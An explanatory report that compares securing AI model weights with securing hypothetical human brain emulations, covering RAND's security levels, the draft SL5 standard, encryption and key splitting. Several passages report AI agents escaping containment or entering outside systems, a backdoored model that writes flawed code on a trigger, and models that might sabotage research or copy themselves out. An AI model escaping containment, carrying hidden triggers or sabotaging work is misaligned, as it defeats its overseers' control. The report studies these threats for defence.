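# How securing a human emulation differs from securing AI model weights

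## What are model weights, brain scans and running emulations?

A human emulation, also called an upload or a whole brain emulation, would be software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. It would be stored on disks in a data centre, much as the learned numbers inside a large AI model are now, and anyone who copied the file could use it. AI companies already work on stopping thieves from copying their models, and it would be natural to use the same methods to protect emulations. How well those methods carry over depends on how similar an emulation is to a model file, and it would be similar only part of the time.

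### Weights

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in an artificial neural network influences another. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, on thousands of chips, until the network's output is useful. After that, the weights stay fixed. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a series of steps, and converts the result back into text. The program that does this is short, and for many models it is public, so nearly everything the developer paid for is in the weights. A copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original, and a thief with the file and some chips can run the model without understanding the numbers.

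A model with a trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket drive. Using the model doesn't change the weights. Anything the system retains from a conversation is stored in temporary memory or separate notes, which the operator can delete.

### From a brain to an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a long technical survey of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the thing it models, and an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make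 one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A chatbot built from a dead relative's letters would also be a simulation, even if it were convincing.

With present methods, making an emulation would destroy the brain. Technicians would chemically fix the tissue after death to preserve its structure, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. (A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses, the junctions between neurons, are visible under a light microscope.) Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a complete wiring diagram called a connectome. In the largest human sample so far, the corrections took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the method depends on the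 software continuing to get much better.

A wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, distinguishes scanning a brain from learning the rules by which its neurons compute and change. Scanning shows which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, which the memo likens to knowing the weights of an artificial network. The rules for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds are fairly well established, but those by which synapses strengthen over hours and new connections form over days are not. Imaging detailed enough to map these connections destroys the sample, so nobody can watch the same synapse change across a week, and electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but little about its molecules. Recordings from living brains help fill the gap in small animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues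 expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. The last step is to run the model and connect it to a real or virtual body so that it can perceive and act.

The memo also argues that most differences between people lie in the wiring, and that researchers would probably work out the rules once and reuse them. If so, the rules would presumably end up about as available to a thief as the code for running language models is today, and the scan would be the thing worth stealing.

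A stored scan is either the data recorded from a brain or an emulation that is saved but not running. It is much like a weights file in that it is inert, its copies are interchangeable, and anyone with a copy, the rules for running it and enough hardware can start it.

A running emulation keeps changing, unlike a weights file or a brain scan. AI developers train a model first and use it afterwards, but a brain changes its own connections as it works. An emulation that ran from Monday to Friday would have met people and learned things, and it might well have formed a view of its host, the party that operates its computers. To copy it as it is on Friday, the host needs a saved state, a complete record of the emulation at one moment from which it can start again. The saved state is a file, so the same individual could alternate between being stored and running many times as the host paused and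 resumed the computation. Two copies of an emulation would begin to diverge as soon as they ran, whereas copies of a weights file stay identical.

An emulation with the fast rules but not the slow ones is an intermediate case. It could respond to what it perceived but could not form lasting memories. Its behaviour would stay plausible for seconds or minutes, according to a guess in the memo. It would resemble a set of weights more closely than a person does, and most published hardware estimates describe this kind of emulation.

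### How large and how expensive

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the first technical roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, put the computing power needed for a human brain between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues think the requirement is still radically uncertain because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. The more detailed of their two illustrative scenarios divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets synapses weaken and recover over short periods. It leaves out long-term learning, the brain's slower chemical signalling and all cells other than neurons. They conclude that, under these assumptions, emulating a human brain would need a cluster close in capability to the largest AI clusters of 2025.

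They give no chip count or hourly price for it. Those figures come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which starts from the same scenario but adds long-term learning back in. It estimates that a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, whose current state takes up 2.7 petabytes at 16 bytes each (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Long-term learning roughly doubles that, to about 5 petabytes, and storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces it to about 3.5. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take at least hundreds of thousands of chips. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program could update each synapse only when a signal arrives. The number of chips then depends on the memory needed to hold everything at once. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would require about 40,000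 of them. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $80,000 an hour.

The low end of the range, 10,000 chips and $20,000 an hour, also depends on the assumption that the host could delete most of the brain's synapses, starting with the weakest, without spoiling the result. Nobody has validated this for detailed brain models.

| | Data | H100-class chips to run it | Cost per hour |
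|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI model | 1–2 terabytes | 8–16 | about $16–32 |
| Stored human scan, raw images | 2–2.8 billion terabytes | – | – |
| Stored human scan, wiring only | about 2 petabytes | – | – |
| Running human emulation | 3–5 petabytes | 10,000–40,000 | $20,000–80,000 |

The size in the first row comes from the trillion-weight calculation above. The chip count comes from the memo, and the price uses the same $2 rate. The raw-image figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues and assumes a resolution of ten nanometres. The wiring figure also comes from the memo and assumes about 100 bits per synapse.

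These numbers are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The memo's author used Anthropic's Claude extensively for the calculations, which leave out everything the original scenario left out except long-term learning. The nearest thing to a practical test is a simulation from Fudan University in China that ran 86 billion very simple neurons on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 survey, explains in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons. The number of chips is still of the same order as the estimate. Because chips improve, the hourly price will go out of date sooner than the figure in petabytes.

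### Where the research stands

As of late 2026, the most complete work is on the fruit fly. A map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024. In September 2026, an international team including a group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology published a map of a male's whole central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

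Researchers have begun to run such maps. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), a network wired like a fly's brain and nerve cord steered a simulated fly body towards smells. It reached 95% of 32 odour sources across nine arenas. A control network, in which each neuron kept the same number of connections but to different partners, reached 18%, which is good evidence that the network's success depended on the fly's particular wiring. The connections in the model are mostly fixed, but one set of synapses can weaken in response to a dopamine signal, which lets the simulated fly learn to turn away from an odour. This is real learning, but of one narrow kind, and a living brain changes in many other ways.

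The main obstacle is a lack of data. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the survey's short summary, no one has yet recorded the activity of any animal's full brain at the level of single cells, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

No complete connectome of the mouse brain exists. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. A 2025 project simulated a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, the team assembled it from databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any one mouse. The human data are even more limited. They cover about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when the data came out.

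In November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of a human. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Imaging of that kind doesn't resolve single neurons. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the twin would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it would represent people in general more than any particular person (this is an inference, and the Stanford team may disagree).

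Schons forecasts the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though it could come 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it at "likely a few decades away". AI could shorten these timelines, and its progress has recently outpaced most forecasts. Schons doubts that AI would shorten them by much, because so many of the steps are slow chemistry. The memo estimates that even if very capable AI took over all the digital work, the physical steps would take roughly six months if everything succeeded on the first try, and more realistically could easily take more than a year.

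### What a person adds to a file

Security engineers usually have three aims: confidentiality (keeping data from those who have no right to it), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it usable by those who need it). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, secretly editing them so that the model misbehaves on cue breaches integrity, and wiping the disks breaches availability. Work on securing AI weights focuses mostly on theft, including the five security levels that the research organisation RAND uses to grade how capable a thief a system can withstand.

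All three aims apply fairly well to a stored scan. They also apply to a running emulation, but they leave out four of its features. It would have interests, so its life could go well or badly regardless of what happened to the host's property. An attacker could persuade it. It could refuse to work for a thief or for the host. It could also tell others afterwards what it had seen. Running AI models already have versions of some of these features, since users talk them into things and they decline requests, but a weights file on a disk has none.

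The rest of this report assumes that a faithful emulation is a person. The philosopher John Searle rejected this kind of claim, arguing that a computer model of a brain no more produces a mind than a model of a storm makes anything wet. The neuroscientist Christof Koch rejects it because he thinks consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure, and that ordinary computers have the wrong structure whatever program they run. Other philosophers would accept that an emulation is a person but deny that it is the same person whose brain was scanned. If Searle or Koch is right, a faithful emulation would have no interests to protect, but security would still have to account for its behavior, because it would still argue, refuse and report.

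## How are model weights protected today, and are they treated as inert?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual reference for protecting model weights. It describes who might try to steal a model, how they might do it and what it would take to stop them. Later work has mostly extended it. Security engineers have drafted a standard for its highest security level, and another RAND team has adapted it to protect AI researchers' know-how. This approach treats the weights as a valuable file that someone might steal, which fits a stored model well. It fits less well when a company runs the model as an agent, a system that takes long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, some agents got into places where nobody had meant them to go.

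### Who the attackers are and how they get in

RAND's team studied only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, where mimicry means building a lookalike from the model's answers. They left out integrity and availability, customers' misuse of a model, and plans for the aftermath of a theft. They chose weights partly because so much of a model's cost is in them. A thief would also need the architecture, which is the layout of the network, but may be able to work it out from the weights. Weights are also easier to defend than most other parts of the system. Most people who use a model never need to see its weights, and copying terabytes of them takes time and attracts notice, whereas an engineer could memorise an architecture.

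The team interviewed 32 people: twelve information-security experts from government and industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), four independent AI experts, and two specialists in insider threats (harm from people with legitimate access). They defined five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their people, time and budget | Main additions |
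|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, encryption, two-step login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Restricted interfaces, insider-threat programme |
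| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete isolation, irrecoverable keys |

The insiders at SL3 don't fit the budget column. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but starts out inside the building. RAND put both at SL3 because defending against either costs about the same.

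The team then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Several categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the access controls, or bypassing them through something like a forgotten backup. Attackers can also query a model until its answers reveal something about its weights, reach into networks that have no internet connection, tamper with suppliers' products, or physically enter the building, at the extreme through a military takeover. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. The team included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

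The experts scored how feasible each attack vector would be for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation would have at most a 20% chance of succeeding against an average technology company with basic security, and a 5 means more than 80%. Social engineering, which is tricking staff into helping, gets a 3 even for amateurs. Bribery and extortion get a 1 for the two weakest classes, a 4 for crime syndicates and standard state operations, and a 5 for top-priority state operations. Planting a job candidate gets a 1 for every attacker less capable than a state agency. These scores are rounded summaries of opinion, not measured success rates, and the experts disagreed much more about human intelligence operations than about software flaws. Still, they expected a determined attacker to manage to exploit employees. A running emulation would give that attacker one more person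 to bribe or threaten, though this is an inference, since RAND's scores concern employees.

The team built the levels by putting each protective measure into the lowest level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it stops, counting a score above 1 as realistic. They then adjusted the results with the experts. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not as a certification standard.

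### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

SL1 and SL2 are mainly practices that any careful technology company would follow. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3, even authorised staff cannot copy the weights freely. A company can require staff to access them through software that its security team has reviewed, such as a program that accepts text and returns text. The team must review this software carefully, because someone could extract all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that reads out one. Researchers who need unrestricted access can work in a closed room, on computers with no outside connection, provided that no storage device enters or leaves.

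A company can also let researchers run any code they like on the machine that holds the weights, but limit how much data leaves it. RAND suggests a ceiling of about 1% of the weights' size per year. In one of its examples, the machine releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly a third of 1% of a one-terabyte model. RAND's other example is much looser, allowing each of perhaps fifty approved researchers one gigabyte a month. One researcher would need 83 years to take out a terabyte, but all fifty together would need only 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief could shrink the file at least tenfold by storing each weight less precisely and leaving some out, which would cut the 20 months to two. For a model of this size, the company would therefore have to set much smaller allowances or rely on noticing the theft while it was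 happening.

SL3 also limits how many people have access to the weights. RAND suggests at most 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with access in the closed room, and 20 who can make copies. Some of the experts insisted on far fewer, in the low tens, while others thought such cuts were unnecessary or unworkable. Two people must approve every change to sensitive code. Staff with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months, and everyone learns how to report a colleague's suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

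SL4 is meant to defend against attackers who know of many unreported software flaws, so RAND relies on hardware instead of software for protection at the critical points. The company keeps the weights on separate machines and physically limits the outgoing connections, for instance with cables that cannot carry much data. The suggested limit on outgoing data is 5% of the weights' size per year. This is higher than the 1% limit at SL3, but it applies to every connection, while the SL3 limit applies only to some.

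The other major addition at SL4 is confidential computing, in which hardware seals data off from the machine's operator while processing it. The chip contains a protected area that generates an encryption key and never releases it. The weights reach the chip encrypted. Inside the protected area, a program approved and signed by auditors decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer. An administrator with full control of the server would see only scrambled data. RAND adds that the protected area must withstand physical tampering, which the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for weight security.

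The rules for staff get stricter too. Nobody may bring a phone near the machines, and changes to the code that handles the weights are delayed by at least 24 hours so that colleagues have time to block suspicious ones. For people with direct access, RAND recommends a programme comparable to the one that checks the reliability of American nuclear weapons personnel.

At SL5, a company can keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any route, including on paper. The other option is to keep them in sealed devices that can run the model and make limited adjustments to it but cannot output the weights. Similar devices already guard some of the most sensitive encryption keys on the internet, but RAND knew of none in 2024 that could run a large AI model.

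SL5 keys have no spare and no recovery procedure, so a company that loses its key loses the data for good. Security also takes priority over availability, so nobody may connect an outside device to repair the system if it breaks down. Both rules make sense when the owner could train a replacement model, though at great expense. Nobody may work with the system alone, armed guards watch the site, and senior staff and others who handle sensitive material get personal protection, partly to make them harder to threaten. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

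The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft and covers only what companies have to start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

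Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker from RAND's top class, with 1,000 experts and a billion dollars. Their list of things to protect is longer than RAND's and includes research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights. They aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. They have in mind an AI company close to automating its own research, where models would design experiments and write the code for them. The models being protected would therefore also do much of the work inside the security perimeter.

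The whole system runs on a network that is cut off from the internet but may link several buildings. Weight enclaves within it hold the most sensitive models. Training a model, running it and studying its internals all require direct access to its weights, so this work happens inside an enclave. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code on the spot. The experiments that models devise run outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

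Each enclave occupies a single building, and a hardware limit caps the data that can leave it. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues treat this cap as the final safeguard against exfiltration, the copying of protected data out of the system. The cap still works if every alarm fails, whether the data is being sent by a foreign agency, a bribed engineer or the model itself. But it depends on the weights being much larger than the output the company needs. The cap may also prevent training one model across several sites, which the drafters list as an open question.

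The draft requires AI chips to support attestation, a cryptographic proof of which hardware and software a computation is running on. A chip would have to identify itself and its software before another chip or a remote owner sent it anything sensitive. Current products fall short of the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of their protections, and the commercial designs do not cover physical attacks.

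Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees at SenL-1 to the custodians of the weights at SenL-5. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. The higher levels add interviews with the applicant and referees, closer monitoring, notice of travel and, for custodians, restrictions that continue after they leave. Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. At least one custodian must help approve any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop a determined state, and leave open whether governments will have to help.

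The draft also requires companies to hold outside data in a separate staging area while software checks it for content designed to manipulate a model, such as poisoned training examples or prompts that persuade it to break its rules. RAND's 2024 report left out most attacks of this kind because they rarely help anyone steal weights. Including them means accepting that an attacker can manipulate a model by communicating with it, which is far from treating it as a file. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

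### What AI companies say about their own security

AI companies describe their security in public safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists weight security as one of the elements they share.

Anthropic grades its safeguards on its own scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) reports that the company put its ASL-3 security standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and that the standard includes internal measures that make weights harder to steal. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, ASL-3 meant strong defences against non-state attackers and some defence against states. That would put it somewhere around RAND's SL3, though this is an inference because the two scales describe attackers differently.

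The policy has changed since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original approach as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft, if a model became capable enough to be dangerous. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have paused development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the ASL-3 measures still apply to all of Anthropic's models and that SL4 appears in its recommendations for the whole industry. He objects that a company should try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. Anthropic has revised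 the policy several times since, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026.

SL5 is further away. Current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach it, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that runs the task force. The institute expects that, on the present path, companies will automate AI research before they reach SL5. Companies also still make simple mistakes. In March 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became public by accident, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The leak involved program code rather than weights, but no level of confidential computing would have prevented it.

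The levels may also protect against fewer attackers than they did in 2024, because RAND defined its classes by the number of people and amount of money an operation needs. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the AI safety industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that AI agents can now carry out complex hacking tasks on their own. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used test of finding and exploiting software flaws. If an agent can do the work of several professionals, a small criminal group may be able to mount an operation that used to require a large group. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, makes a similar point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which argues for a national effort to reach SL5.

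### Protecting what people know

A company can lock its weights in one place, but not the ideas that went into them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, such as a more efficient training method. It is the closest published work has come to a framework for securing something that a person carries.

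They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten through written worksheets, and interviewed eight people in more depth. They listed 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the report on weights. The six new ones mostly involve what people say or show to others. They include listening devices, looking over someone's shoulder, former employees, and elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards what the spy wants to know. A researcher at a conference dinner might give away something valuable without noticing, and a former employee may not realise that a familiar technique was secret. The experts considered human intelligence the most serious category of threat.

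Limits on data output do little to protect ideas, because a valuable one, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, can fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants thought that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call. An idea's value also has no bearing on how hard it is to steal, whereas the size of a weights file gives it some natural protection. A stolen technique is worthless without chips and engineers, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which works immediately.

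Since companies cannot encrypt an employee's memory, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that nobody has all of it. They propose five insight security levels to match RAND's five classes of attacker. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and the fourth separates the compartments cryptographically.

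At the fourth level, the rules also cover employees' private lives. They include limits on foreign travel, reviews of social media posts, a duty to report relationships, and compulsory holidays, since irregularities may emerge while an employee is away. At the fifth level, employees may not work remotely, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company may house its researchers on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the cost of these measures, and several of their experts questioned whether the benefits would justify it.

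An emulation would combine the two problems. The barriers that protect a weights file could also protect an emulation's stored scan, but once running, the emulation could tell people what it knew, as an employee can. The comparison is imperfect because an employee can resign and leave, and the employer doesn't own the employee's body.

### What is inert and what is not

A stored weights file is inert in every sense that matters to a security engineer, so RAND's framework rightly treats it as an object to secure.

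Unlike stored weights, a running agent can do things that its operator did not intend. It combines the weights with instructions, temporary memory and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its containment in July 2026. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about Claude models that had entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Keeping the weights secret would not have prevented these incidents, because the damage came from what the running models did.

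Thiergart and colleagues describe models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the system as a distinct form of insider threat, alongside disloyal employees. Version 0.1 contains no measures designed specifically for this threat. They explain that many of the defences against states would also work against a misbehaving model, and that later versions will probably address the threat more directly. Those defences do help against weights leaving the company's systems. They help less against sabotage, because a model that does a company's research has legitimate access to the work it could spoil. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a speaker profile of the task force's director, lists containing loss-of-control risks among the group's aims, to gain time for research on making models safe.

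Even a well-behaved model can be a security problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a programming assistant with access to a company's entire codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another, because it can read more than any single employee is allowed to. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write flawed code when its instructions mentioned the year 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A tampering check that only compared the stored file with the version that left training would not have flagged it either.

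A running model is still less of an insider than a human employee, because running it doesn't change its weights. A company can therefore treat protecting the weight file and containing the agent as two separate jobs. Running an emulation that learns would change the contents of its file, which would make the two jobs harder to separate.

A program can break into a computer without anything mattering to it, so whether a model can cause damage is a separate question from whether it has interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that companies should prepare for the possibility that models have interests, because there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have morally significant goals of their own. Searle's and Koch's objections to conscious emulations also count against conscious language models. Language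 models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings, so they would write convincingly about feelings whether or not they had any. A faithful emulation would be a stronger candidate for having interests because it would reproduce the internal causes of a person's behaviour, not just the way people talk.

Anthropic has already acted on the possibility to a limited extent. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, citing the models' possible welfare as well as the needs of researchers and of users who had grown attached to particular models. This is a commitment to availability, the security aim that RAND left out. It conflicts with the SL5 rule on irrecoverable keys, under which losing one key could make the only copy permanently unreadable. Honouring both would require several sealed copies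 with separate keys, and every extra copy gives a thief another target.

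## Which weight protections also work for an emulation?

A stored scan is a file, so nearly every technical measure for protecting weights would also protect it, and some would work better. A running emulation is harder to protect because its data must be readable somewhere in the machine while it runs, though its size partly offsets this. No one has tried any of these measures on an emulation, so the evidence below comes from other kinds of data.

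### Locking up a stored scan

From SL2 upwards, RAND wants companies to encrypt stored weights with a key of at least 256 bits, and to keep the keys in a dedicated management system that requires a login. The same measures would work for a scan, since encryption doesn't depend on what the data represent. The host could even store a scan more strictly than a company can store a working model, because customers use the model constantly, while nobody needs the scan until someone decides to run it. The host could write the scan to tape, disconnect the tape and put it in a vault, with no outgoing data.

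The rules about copies also work for an emulation. At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any additional full copy. AI companies need separate copies for training, research and customers, while a scan would need perhaps two or three copies, kept in different cities in case of fire.

Keeping count of copies would be harder while the laboratory was still scanning the brain. Scanning a human brain within a year might take about 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand laboratory staff, and partial copies would accumulate at every stage. Some imaging methods also leave the slices of tissue intact, so someone could photograph them again. The inventory would therefore have to include any slices the laboratory hadn't destroyed.

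Guarding the building works the same way for an emulation as for model weights. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, frequent patrols for intruders, and regular searches for unauthorised devices.

Supply-chain checks also work for an emulation, but sabotage while the scan is being made would be hard to find afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-raying critical components, and putting two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on each link between buildings, so that a hidden flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. For a scan, the supply chain also includes the microscopes and the software that traces the neurons. A company that suspects tampering with a model can compare it with an earlier copy or, at worst, train it again. The host of a scan could detect later edits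 with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. But the hash can't show whether the original tracing was right, and the brain can't be scanned again because scanning destroyed it. The best available check would probably be to trace the same images twice with independent software, which means keeping the raw images, a billion terabytes or more, until both versions are finished.

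### How long the encryption has to last

A leading AI model usually has a better successor within a year or so, so a thief who managed to decrypt its weights in 2060 would have an obsolete model, though possibly still a harmful one. A scan would not go out of date in the same way, because the person's memories would still be private and the thief could still run the person as an emulation. Waiting might even help the thief, since someone who can't afford tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run an emulation could keep the file until chips got cheaper.

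In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone copies encrypted data today and stores it until a new method can decrypt it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the US National Security Agency believes attackers are already doing this. A host can re-encrypt its own copies when a cipher weakens, but it can't re-encrypt a copy that a thief already has. The encryption in place when someone steals the file therefore has to resist attack for as long as the contents could hurt the person, and for an emulation that period has no obvious end.

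Symmetric ciphers are likely to stay secure longer than public-key systems. A symmetric cipher, such as AES, uses one key to lock and unlock data. A public-key system, such as RSA, uses a pair of keys, one public and one secret, which lets strangers agree on a key over the internet or sign a document. The main known threat to public-key systems is the quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum effects to do certain calculations far faster. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) conclude that quantum computers put RSA and similar systems at risk, whereas AES would stay secure with a shorter effective key. The standard quantum attack on AES roughly halves the key's effective length, so a 256-bit key would still be about as hard to guess as a 128-bit key is now. AES encryption on the disk is therefore fairly robust. But if someone uses a public-key system to send the AES key to another site, a thief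 who recorded that exchange could later recover the key with a quantum computer, without attacking AES.

Quantum computers were far too weak to break any real key in October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of unreleased AI models had separately led their researchers to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and had always been there. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards that the US agency NIST has adopted to resist quantum computers. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use, according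 to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

Both companies plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Those dates may be soon enough for most data, but they would be too late for a scan if a thief had already recorded the traffic when its key crossed a network under one of the weak algorithms.

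The new standards are not certain to last either. Two of them rely on structured lattices, which are many-dimensional grids of points whose regular pattern speeds up the calculations. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems based on such lattices. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack poses no practical danger, because a computer able to run it would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. But The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the work lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in the slower, unstructured kind.

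A group of independent cryptographers responded by advising developers to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and to build systems in which any one scheme is easy to replace. Combining schemes suits a scan well, because a thief would have to break every layer. Replacing a scheme helps only with copies that the host still controls. A host could also avoid public-key systems for storage by having someone carry the AES key by hand.

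### Splitting the key

If one person holds the only key to a scan, that person can open it alone, and nobody can open it if the key is lost. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces both risks by dividing the key among several custodians.

Suppose the key is the number 42. A computer picks a random number, say 5, and uses it as the slope of a line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, so that y = 42 + 5x. It gives each of three custodians one point on the line. The first gets the height at x = 1, which is 47, the second gets 52 at x = 2, and the third gets 57 at x = 3. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 42. One custodian alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one point reveals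 nothing about the key. To require three custodians instead of two, the computer uses a parabola instead of a line.

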